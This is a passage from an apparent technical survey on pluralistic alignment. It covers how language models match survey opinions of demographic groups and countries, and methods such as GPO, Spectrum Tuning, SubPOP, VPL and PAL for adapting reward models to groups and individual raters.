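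Training on human feedback changed whose answers the models resembled. The base models, which had only learned to predict internet text, answered most like moderates and people with lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models answered more like liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. It reproduced the most common view among liberals and moderates but not the disagreement within those groups. Its alignment score was 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for the very conservative, while the small base model ada scored about 0.80 and 0.81 for the same groups.

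Santurkar and colleagues asked models 500 contentious questions, naming one of 22 groups in the prompt. This helped most models match the group's answers slightly better, but they still matched some groups better than others. The test favored the models because, for each question, the researchers used whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers, which requires already knowing those answers.

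Durmus and colleagues audited one Anthropic model and found that, without any steering, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could also be far from those of all these people. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

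The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers became most similar to those of the named country, but they could still differ greatly from what people there actually say. For example, about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8 percent of the time by default and 73.9 percent of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. With the Russian prompt, it gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 percent, although 42 percent of Russians choose it. In its written explanation, the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity.

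The label moved the model away from its default, but the model overshot the real figure by more than 40 points, answering as though most Russians shared a view that fewer than a third of them hold. Such stereotyping is easy to miss in an average over many questions, because the country's score can improve while some answers become exaggerated.

Translating the question didn't solve the problem either. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. In another example, 57 percent of Turks said the government should be able to stop people calling for violent protests. The model agreed when told in English to answer as a Turk, but defended free speech when asked in Turkish.

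### Learning a group from 15 or 20 answers

A model given only a group's label relies on whatever it associates with that group. The alternative is to show it some of the group's actual answers. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses meta-learning across groups to train a separate small model to predict a group's other answers from such examples.

1. The language model reads a question together with one of its answer options. GPO averages the model's internal vectors for all the tokens into a single vector $x$, called an embedding. It pairs this with $y$, the share of the group that chose the option.
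2. For each training group, GPO randomly splits the questions into context, where it can see the group's answers, and targets, where it has to predict them. All the options of one question stay on the same side of the split.
3. A small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, reads the context pairs and the target embeddings and predicts the missing shares. Training repeats this with new splits and different groups.
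4. For a group outside the training set, the researchers supply a few of its answers as context. The transformer predicts the rest without any further training, and a final step makes the predicted shares for each question sum to one.

Training maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\left(y_i^g \mid x_{1:n}^g,\, y_{1:m}^g\right)\right]$$

where $g$ is a randomly chosen training group, the first $m$ of its $n$ pairs are the context, and $\theta$ stands for the small transformer's weights. The language model's own weights never change.

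A masking rule lets each context pair draw on all the other context pairs, and lets each target draw on the context but not on other targets. GPO also omits the position markers that transformers normally use to track word order. As a result, its prediction for a question doesn't depend on the order of the group's answers or on which other questions it predicts. This design scored about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a standard transformer on the alignment measure.

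Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US groups from OpinionQA and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. They trained on 40, 60 or 80 percent of the groups and held out the rest. The base models were Alpaca-7B, which received 15 context examples, and Llama2-13B-chat, which received 20. On average, GPO scored 7.1 percent higher than the next-best method on the US groups and 8.4 percent higher on the countries. The next-best method on the US groups was the language model itself, fine-tuned across groups to learn from examples in its prompt.

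When the model was given the same number of examples in its prompt without any training, it scored lower than the unadapted model. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the prompt's format was the cause. The prompt listed the group's percentages for earlier questions and then asked the model to pick one option as a member of the group, which is unlike most text a model learns from.

Telling GPO which group it was predicting lowered its score on the US groups in all three splits, for example from 0.946 to 0.926. The researchers suggest that the small transformer lacks the general knowledge to use an unfamiliar group's name. The group's answers were enough for GPO to work without a label.

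The results are less impressive than "unseen groups" suggests, partly because the US groups overlap. A model that trains on Protestants and conservatives has already learned from many of the people in a held-out group of Republicans. The training groups also answered the same survey questions, so GPO could learn how others responded to a question before predicting the new group's answer. Zhao and colleagues compared GPO with seven baselines, but not with the average answer of the training groups, which would probably score well because most groups resemble the population. Their charts show GPO separating groups on individual questions, such as Hindus and college graduates on climate change. This is some evidence that GPO does more than predict the average answer, but the charts don't measure how much more.

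The GPO experiments also included individuals, with 100 people sampled from each of 15 surveys. Each method used 12 of a person's 30 answers to predict the other 18, and GPO predicted the chosen options more accurately than the other methods across the 15 surveys. Predicting individuals is a harder test of adaptation than predicting groups, because two people with the same demographic traits can give different answers.

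Both base models are now several generations old, so the size of GPO's lead is mainly of historical interest. The poor results from putting examples in the prompt matter more, because prompting is the easiest way to adapt a model and later work suggests that the format was not the only cause of those results.

### Why examples in the prompt had so little effect

Alpaca and Llama2-chat had both gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of training makes models worse at learning from examples of what a particular person or group thinks.

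Sorensen and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On tests of knowledge and ability, where each question has a correct answer, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The instruction-tuned models could still use examples to work out what a task was, but had trouble using them to move away from their initial predictions. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may make those predictions too strong for a few examples to override, but they did not test this explanation.

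Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains the pretrained model on tasks that have a range of valid answers. The researchers assembled more than 90 such tasks and held some out for testing. Each training example contains a description of the task, followed by many inputs and outputs in random order, often all from one person. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. When it predicts the first output, it has little information besides the description, so its best prediction matches the distribution of answers in the population. With each further output, it can narrow its prediction to fit the person. Training omits the description one time in five, so that the model has to rely on the examples.

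The table shows results for individual respondents to the World Values Survey, which was not in the training data. Each model was given 1 to 21 of a person's answers before predicting the next one. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better.

| Base model | Pretrained: accuracy, loss | Instruction-tuned: accuracy, loss | Spectrum-tuned: accuracy, loss |
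|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1%, 1.50 | 40.4%, 4.10 | 42.6%, 1.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1%, 1.74 | 40.6%, 4.35 | 44.3%, 1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6%, 1.57 | 39.4%, 1.76 | 41.7%, 1.42 |

The accuracies are similar, but the losses differ widely. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.36 means the model typically gives the person's answer a probability of 26 percent, while a loss of 4.10 means less than 2 percent. Instruction-tuned Gemma predicts the person's answer nearly as often as the other versions, but when it is wrong, it tends to give that answer almost no probability. Santurkar and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in text-davinci-003.

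Spectrum Tuning therefore helps mostly by improving the model's probabilities. It raised accuracy on this survey by 0.1 to 3.2 points over the pretrained model, and the tuned model still predicted fewer than half of people's answers correctly. It also slightly lowered the loss on GlobalOpinionQA, from 14.4 to 14.0 for Gemma, compared with 21.5 for the instruction-tuned version. A developer who wants a model that learns from survey answers could get much of the improvement over the instruction-tuned version by using the pretrained model, though it is much less convenient as an assistant.

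### Training directly on survey results

Another approach still identifies a group by its demographic label, but trains the model on measured opinions instead of relying on the model's own associations with the label. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution. The training questions come from Pew surveys that OpinionQA leaves out. Another 133 questions, used only for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

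The model reads a group label and a question, and training minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}} \,\|\, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_a P_{\text{human}}(a) \log \frac{P_{\text{human}}(a)}{P_{\text{model}}(a)}$$

over the answer options $a$. The penalty is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. Training only on each group's most common answer would instead push the model toward certainty, even when the group is split 51 to 49.

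The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from 22 US groups on OpinionQA.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group label as an earlier survey answer | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Label plus five of the group's answer distributions | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

An even spread over the options scores 0.178, so Llama-2-7B with a label was barely better than guessing. The distance between a group and a random resample of its own members is 0.031, which is about as close as any method could get. Fine-tuning removed roughly 40 percent of the avoidable error for Llama-3-70B, and the fine-tuned 7B model beat the prompted 70B model. Adding examples to the prompt made all four models worse, as in the GPO experiments, even though Suh and colleagues picked the five questions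 most similar to the one being asked.

On the General Social Survey, fine-tuning reduced the distance for Llama-3-70B from 0.160 to 0.096. This is stronger evidence of generalization than the GPO tests, because both the questions and the institution were new. Suh and colleagues also report that the gains extend to groups outside the training data.

SubPOP needs no answers from the group it predicts, so it is useful for pilot-testing surveys, as Suh and colleagues intend. It is less suited to adapting an assistant to one person. Training on real response distributions corrects the model's errors about what Southerners think, but the model still makes the same prediction for everyone identified only as a Southerner. Some of the questions also concern facts more than values, such as how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man.

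*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) helps show how much of the improvement comes from learning about opinions. Jo trained a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, to match the answer shares for 70 percent of the OpinionQA questions, without group labels. Its average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on the unseen questions, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset.

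Jo also tried adjusting the original model's temperature, a single number that controls how evenly the model spreads probability across answers without changing their ranking. The best setting reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of fine-tuning's improvement, even though temperature contains no information about what anyone thinks. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question reduced the distance to 0.11, slightly better than fine-tuning, but this requires knowing the survey answers in advance.

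The same issue affects Jo's results across topics. Training on one topic improved predictions on another in all but one combination. Among the largest gains were those in predicting trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19. Jo attributes the pattern to correlations between the topics, which is plausible for the largest gains. But if a model is overconfident on every topic, training on any one of them could improve its predictions on the rest by making its answers less extreme.

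Training on OpinionQA also made Jo's model worse on nearly all of the 15 general-knowledge subjects shown. A version trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud* did better on those subjects, but it broke off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. A 1B model may be unusually fragile, so larger models may not have the same problems, but these results are a reason to run the same checks on them.

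### Filling in answers that nobody collected

Survey data are scarce for many groups. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, let a language model make up the group's answers and then use them as examples. The method starts with random answers to a set of questions for, say, Turkey. It then changes them one at a time, looking for the set in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others. In symbols, it looks for a high value of

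$$\sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other questions and answers}\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the proposed answer to question $x_i$ and a pretrained model supplies the probabilities. Occasionally accepting a worse set early in the search keeps it from getting stuck. An instruction-tuned model then receives the finished set as in-context examples and answers new questions.

With Llama-3.1-70B, the made-up answers worked as well as real ones. On GlobalOpinionQA, the model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7 percent of the time with made-up answers as examples and 71.2 percent with the real majority answers. For Democrats, Republicans and Independents on OpinionQA, it was right 81.9 percent of the time with made-up answers and 81.0 percent with real ones.

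To find out why, Mahbub and colleagues scrambled the answers so that the same proportion was correct but they no longer formed a coherent set. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. On GlobalOpinionQA, the model did no better with the scrambled examples than with the country's name alone. This suggests that the model uses examples mainly to recognize a familiar pattern of opinion, and that scattered errors make this harder.

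In this study, unlike the earlier ones, examples in the prompt clearly helped an instruction-tuned model. The models are newer, but the test is also more forgiving. It scores only whether the model predicts the most common answer, so it treats a country that splits 51 to 49 the same as one that splits 90 to 10. An overconfident model can therefore score well while misrepresenting how divided a group is.

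The method finds the most consistent picture of a country that the model can produce, but it doesn't check that picture against people who live there. Stereotypes can be consistent too, so the picture may be a stereotype. The uneven results fit this concern. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. They improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views are presumably harder to infer from a label. On GlobalOpinionQA, smaller models recovered only about half to two-thirds of the benefit of using real answers.

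A few human answers may make the predictions more accurate. For the three countries with the lowest accuracy, Mahbub and colleagues found the answers that fit least well with the rest, replaced them with human ones, and ran the search again. Replacing four such answers, one in each of four separate runs, raised accuracy for Nigeria by more than 30 points to 70 percent, compared with 42 percent when the four questions were chosen at random.

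| Country | Real answers where the model was least certain | Real answers to random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% |

The researchers picked these countries because their first results were poor, and poor results often improve on a second attempt by luck alone. But the random-question control had the same advantage, so that kind of luck doesn't easily explain the difference for Nigeria. A gain this large from one answer per run suggests that the search is unstable, and the experiment used a single random seed. Asking where the model is least certain is still promising, and it fits the calculation that a well-chosen question can reveal several times as much as a poorly chosen one.

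### What a multiple-choice answer cannot show

All the survey scores above come from picking or weighting fixed options, but people mostly use assistants to write and talk. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether agreement on multiple-choice questions carries over to conversation. Their results give a reason to doubt that it does. Developers had trained some of the models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but these models refused to answer the multiple-choice questions as little as 1 or 2 percent of the time. A survey would therefore find firm opinions in a model that might decline to give any in a chat.

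Even very short free answers are harder to match than lettered options. In Jo's *Family Feud* experiment, the model had to answer questions such as what people read besides books, giving each answer as often as 100 respondents did. Before training, it produced no matching answer for about 30 percent of the questions. Training reduced this to 20 percent, but the average total variation on new questions was still 0.67. Scoring is also less certain, because someone has to decide whether answers such as "umbrella" and "parasol" count as the same.

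GPO's main experiments don't involve generating text. Zhao and colleagues describe how GPO could guide longer responses, but leave testing this to future work. The language model would write several drafts, and GPO would pick the one it predicts the group would prefer.

Mahbub and colleagues tested open-ended writing on politically sensitive US questions. Another language model rated how well each response represented a political group, out of 5. Responses scored 4.29 with made-up examples and 4.44 with real ones. The judge's scores correlate strongly with human ratings (0.88), so these results are meaningful evidence that survey-style steering can affect prose. But the responses represent broad political affiliations, and the example answers also came from language models rather than from members of the groups.

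A survey answer also leaves out the reasons for it. A model could correctly predict that the shopkeeper and the opponent of enforcement cameras both want to keep the current access, but it would still lack the reasons it needs to write each person's letter.

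## Inferring a rater from recorded choices

A survey answer gives a person's position but doesn't show which of two responses they would prefer, so researchers ask people to rate responses or choose between them. Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so a reward model trained on them can learn only a pooled ranking, which has the faults described earlier. When a dataset does identify the rater, a method can infer a vector that represents that person from their choices and use it to score new responses for them.

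### Datasets that record who chose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they think a language model should behave. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers per turn.

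Four ratings yield six preference comparisons, so the opening turns alone can supply up to 36 comparisons per person. Ratings also show roughly how strong a preference is, though two people who like a response equally may rate it 80 and 60. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would have less influence on the ratings.

The samples from the United Kingdom and the United States roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants from other countries are English-speaking online workers, and the whole dataset skews White, Western and educated. A participant's ratings are good evidence about that participant but weaker evidence about their country.

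The survey also shows that people differ in how much they want this kind of adaptation. Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, but their answers on how much it matters that a model reflects their values were spread across the whole scale, with an average of 54 out of 100. What people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for preferring a particular model's answer. A user vector inferred from someone's ratings may therefore differ from how they would describe themselves.

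*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Where participants come from | 75 countries of birth | 5 countries |
| Language | English | Several |
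| Feedback | Ratings from 1 to 100 | Choices, 44% of them with a written explanation |
| Source of the responses | Up to four different models | Sampling designed to make the responses differ in values |

At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses in Community Alignment. That overlap provides the vote shares needed for a calibrated set of reward models. Many annotators also took part in a large number of conversations, so there is more data on each of them.

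### Candidate responses that are too alike

Knowing who made a choice helps little if none of the responses offer what that person wants, as when the wheelchair user could pick only broad expansion or current access. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss and wants a reply that draws on their faith, but sees only secular ones.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, a separate group from the dataset's annotators. The survey used two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy).

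Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, they chose one of four responses: one for each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang and colleagues scored each written response 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores of the responses each person chose. They then used GPT-4o to score 21 language models' open-ended answers to the same prompts.

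In every country, people's scores were spread out on both dimensions, while the models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people's scores lay at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted toward traditional and survival values.

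Chance probably exaggerates the spread among people somewhat. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each person saw only about seven per dimension. With so few, someone who picked at random among the three written responses would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle of the scale. But chance doesn't explain why all 21 models lean the same way, and that lean is what limits preference data.

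Developers usually get candidate responses by drawing several answers independently from a model. Averaged across the models, only 15 percent of sets of four such answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30 percent included at least one with survival values. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that in later turns of PRISM conversations, where both answers came from one model, the answers were more alike and their ratings closer together.

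Zhang and colleagues address this with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear in the same set. They ask one model to write all four responses at once and to make them "represent diverse values". This raised the coverage of traditional values to 60 percent and of survival values to 53 percent, although the instruction named neither.

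The improvement carried over to training. Zhang and colleagues tested four ways of adapting a model, including prompting and DPO, to see whether each could move the model toward either end of the two dimensions. All four did poorly with PRISM's original responses, even though these came from 21 models. All four did substantially better with negatively correlated responses from a single model. A method that can't move a model toward one end of a dimension is unlikely to infer a particular person's mix of values, which is harder.

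The remedy still depends on which differences the model produces when asked for diversity. The model may write a religious reply and a secular one but never a letter that objects to enforcement cameras. Its traditional answers may also be stereotypes, like those the Anthropic model gave when told to respond as a Russian.

### From comparisons to a user vector

Most methods that use these records train one reward model for everybody and give it a user vector as an extra input. Some train a second network, called an encoder, to compute the vector from the person's comparisons. Others keep the shared parts of the reward model fixed and search for the vector that best fits the person's choices. Few-shot preference optimization, by contrast, puts the person's comparisons in the prompt.

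Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), uses an encoder. A few comparisons usually fit several kinds of person, so the encoder outputs a probability distribution over user vectors instead of a single one. If $D_u$ is the set of comparisons from user $u$, training maximizes

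$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\left[\sum_j \log \sigma\left(r(x_j, y_j^+, z) - r(x_j, y_j^-, z)\right)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $z$ is a vector drawn from it, and $y_j^+$ and $y_j^-$ are the chosen and rejected responses to prompt $x_j$. The first term is the Bradley-Terry objective with a reward that depends on $z$, so it favors vectors that make the person's choices probable. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving away from a standard bell curve, which represents knowing nothing about the person.

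Suppose the vector has one number, and the encoder moves its distribution from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) \approx 0.82$. The move improves the objective only if it makes the recorded choices, taken together, about 2.3 times as probable ($e^{0.82} \approx 2.3$). One ambiguous comparison won't raise the probability that much, so the model's estimate stays close to a typical user until there is more evidence.

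Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a related design called a neural process. In its simplest version, the encoder turns each comparison into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and converts the average into one user vector:

$$z_u = h_2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1(y_j^+, y_j^-)\right)$$

The averaging lets the model accept any number of comparisons in any order. Training works much as it does in GPO, with individual users in place of groups. In another version, the encoder's output rescales parts of the language model, so both its writing and the scores of its drafts change with the person.

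PAL restricts where a person's vector can be. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, assume that each person has an ideal response and prefers whichever option is closer to it. They place that ideal among $K$ shared prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{u,k} = 1$$

The chance that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ then rises with

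$$\|f(y') - f(a_u)\|^2 - \|f(y) - f(a_u)\|^2$$

where $f$ is a learned map on which similar responses lie close together. (A second version of PAL lets the prototypes vary with the prompt and scores responses by how well they line up with the user's mixture.) For a new user, the method keeps the map and prototypes fixed and learns only the $K$ weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear version of PAL with enough users in the training data, each person needs to answer only on the order of $K$ comparisons, rather than the $d$ in *One for All*.

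However, PAL can only represent people whose preferences are a mixture of its prototypes. With one prototype for broad expansion and another for current access, it can place the wheelchair user somewhere between the cyclist and the shopkeeper, but it can't represent the resident who objects to cameras. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't generalize to people outside these mixtures, and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

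### Narrowing the weights with three answers

Factorized reward models score a response as a weighted sum of shared reward functions instead of using an ideal point, and they fit only the weights for a new user. Examples include *LoRe*, described earlier, and PReF, from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025).

Suppose a nurse is the new user, and the shared functions are again quiet streets and vehicle access. The letter for broad expansion scores (2, 0), the letter for expansion with exemptions scores (1.5, 1.5), and the letter for current access scores (0, 2). Her weights are $q$ for quiet streets and $v$ for vehicle access, and this time either can be negative. If we plot $(q, v)$ as an arrow on a plane, it can point in any direction before she answers.

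| The nurse's choice | What it implies | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion over current access | $v < q$ | 180° |
| Expansion with exemptions over broad expansion | $v > q/3$ | 27° |
| Against closing one more street on Saturdays, which would add 0.6 to quiet streets and take 1 from vehicle access | $v > 0.6q$ | 14° |

After three sincere answers, her weight on vehicle access must be between 0.6 and 1 times her weight on quiet streets. These answers don't determine whether she would give up 0.8 points of quiet for one point of access, so that would be a good question to ask next.

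Real answers contain mistakes, so the methods don't rule out directions completely. A common approach is to choose the weights that minimize

$$\sum_j \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta_j}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the chosen letter's scores minus the rejected letter's. The last term keeps the weights small until there is good evidence for larger ones. For the nurse's three answers, the solution is about 0.38 for quiet streets and 0.27 for vehicle access. The ratio falls inside the range that her answers allow, but the model gives only a 61 percent chance that she prefers exemptions to current access, although her answers imply it. Three answers can settle the direction of a preference fairly well and still leave its strength uncertain.

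### Accuracy on new people

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on people missing from the training data, using a collection of Reddit post summaries. They gave PAL ten comparisons from each new person. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled comparisons | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DPO with a vector for each known user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
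| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The second row shows why researchers need to test on new people. That method does very well on users it was trained on but treats everyone else as one average person, so for them it does no better than pooling.

PAL's large lead on new people comes from a test in which choices depend only on length, a matter of style. One group prefers the longer summary and a smaller group the shorter one, so PAL had to work out which group each person belonged to. PAL's lead was smaller when the choices came from real people judging images. It predicted 70.5 percent of them, against 68.0 percent for a much larger pooled model. PAL also beat the earlier models when it used a single prototype, which leaves no room for differences between people. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed much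 of the disagreement from such datasets. When they introduced disagreement by giving the images red or blue filters, PAL reached 95.2 percent and the pooled model 75.4 percent.

Kobalczyk and colleagues' synthetic test of their neural process can show how efficiently an encoder uses comparisons. The options are numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two equally common kinds of user. If the numbers are spread evenly, the two kinds disagree on half of all pairs. A pooled model gets the agreed pairs right and guesses on the disputed ones, so its accuracy is 75 percent. One choice on a disputed pair is enough to identify the user, so an ideal method would have an accuracy of $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5^N$ after $N$ random comparisons.

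| Comparisons from the user | Neural process | Ideal method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | Almost 100% |

The neural process needed ten comparisons to learn what an ideal method would learn from about three. Averaging may be part of the reason, since it can dilute one decisive comparison with several uninformative ones. The test problem is also easy, with only two kinds of user, who never make mistakes.

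PReF has the most direct evidence from people. Shenfeld and colleagues inferred each participant's weights from about ten answers and used those weights to adapt a model's responses. In their human evaluation, judges preferred the adapted responses to GPT-4o's defaults in 67 percent of comparisons.

This result is stronger than a prediction about planted preferences because the participants were real people, but it doesn't show how much each person's own weights contributed. If the shared reward functions capture qualities that most people like, responses adapted with somebody else's weights might also beat the default. The win rate also doesn't show whether people preferred the adapted responses for their values or their style.

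### Benchmarks from 2026

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out general quality as an explanation. They took 2,830 questions from an existing dataset that lists the points each asker wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that addressed those points and one that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher.

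The highest score by a reward model in any of the three subject areas was 75.94 percent, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. The tests used models from early 2026 or before. When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash the asker's actual list of points, it got 98 to 99 percent right, so the pairs themselves are not ambiguous.

The 76 percent figure comes from the main test, in which the models saw the question and the two responses but nothing about who was asking, so it does not show a failure to use what is known about a person. The models had to rely on what people usually want, which Ma and colleagues say partly overlaps with what these askers wanted. Human annotators also rated the rejected responses about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and this difference in general quality could help a model that knows nothing about the asker.

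In a separate test, the researchers did supply the asker's history. Adding the raw history to the input made general reward models worse. Their scores recovered, and often exceeded the original ones, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the asker probably wanted. The researchers also trained VPL, PAL and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with a profile of each user as input. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three subject areas.

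| Method, with a user profile | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68–69% | 60–62% |
| VPL | 56–57% | 63–71% |
| PAL | 51–56% | 52–57% |

VPL beats the ordinary reward model on the larger base model and loses to it on the smaller one, so the choice of base model matters at least as much as the method. The benchmark is also a poor fit for VPL and PAL. It has only one question per person, so both methods had to use a written profile instead of past choices, and the results are weak evidence of how well they infer a user vector from comparisons.

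High accuracy on the benchmark doesn't guarantee useful output either. Ma and colleagues had six general reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and another language model judged the picks against the asker's list. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second. The overall rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged quality of the picks was 0.26, which is weak but higher than for the two older personalized benchmarks they tried.

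*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) does use past choices in its comparison of VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRe and GPO. The task is to explain why a product or place suits a particular user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 candidate explanations for each case, and each method picked one. The researchers scored each pick by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the pick's wording appears in the same order in the text the user wrote.

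| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Ma and colleagues' own ranker | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| *LoRe* | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Language-model judge with a written persona | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

The score in the last row is close to chance. All the trained methods beat it, and Ma and colleagues' ranker did about as well as VPL without any preference comparisons from the user.

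The researchers then gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters or examples. This changed the score by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. GPO's lead over the persona judge on Amazon is about 90 times that, so almost none of that lead came from information about the individual. The methods had mostly learned what this kind of text generally looks like. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the candidates already reflecting the user, because the model had the user's profile when it wrote them.

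Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in preference datasets. If the candidates hardly differ in what matters to the user, a user vector can do little to help choose between them. The result doesn't show that VPL or PReF would fail to tell the cyclist's letter from the shopkeeper's. Text overlap is also only a stand-in for preference. The researchers used it to create the comparisons from which the methods learned about each user, so no person chose between the responses at any stage. But swapping users' parameters is an easy test to run, and without it, a gain over a pooled reward model isn't good evidence that a method has learned anything about individuals.

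### Stretching a group's few labels

A community may be able to supply a few hundred comparisons but not the tens of thousands that developers typically use to train a model. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) uses the small set to label a large one.

1. People from the group label up to 500 pairs of responses.
2. A language model reads each response, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at layers near the middle of the network.
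3. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones.
4. The probe labels about 50,000 new pairs by marking the response with the higher score as chosen.
5. The language model trains on those labels with DPO or a similar method.

On a standard dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe picked the same response as the human annotators 58 to 62 percent of the time. Human annotators agree with each other about 63 percent of the time on that dataset, so a much higher score was unlikely. According to a language-model judge, training on the probe's 50,000 labels worked better than training directly on the original 500 for four of the five language models tested.

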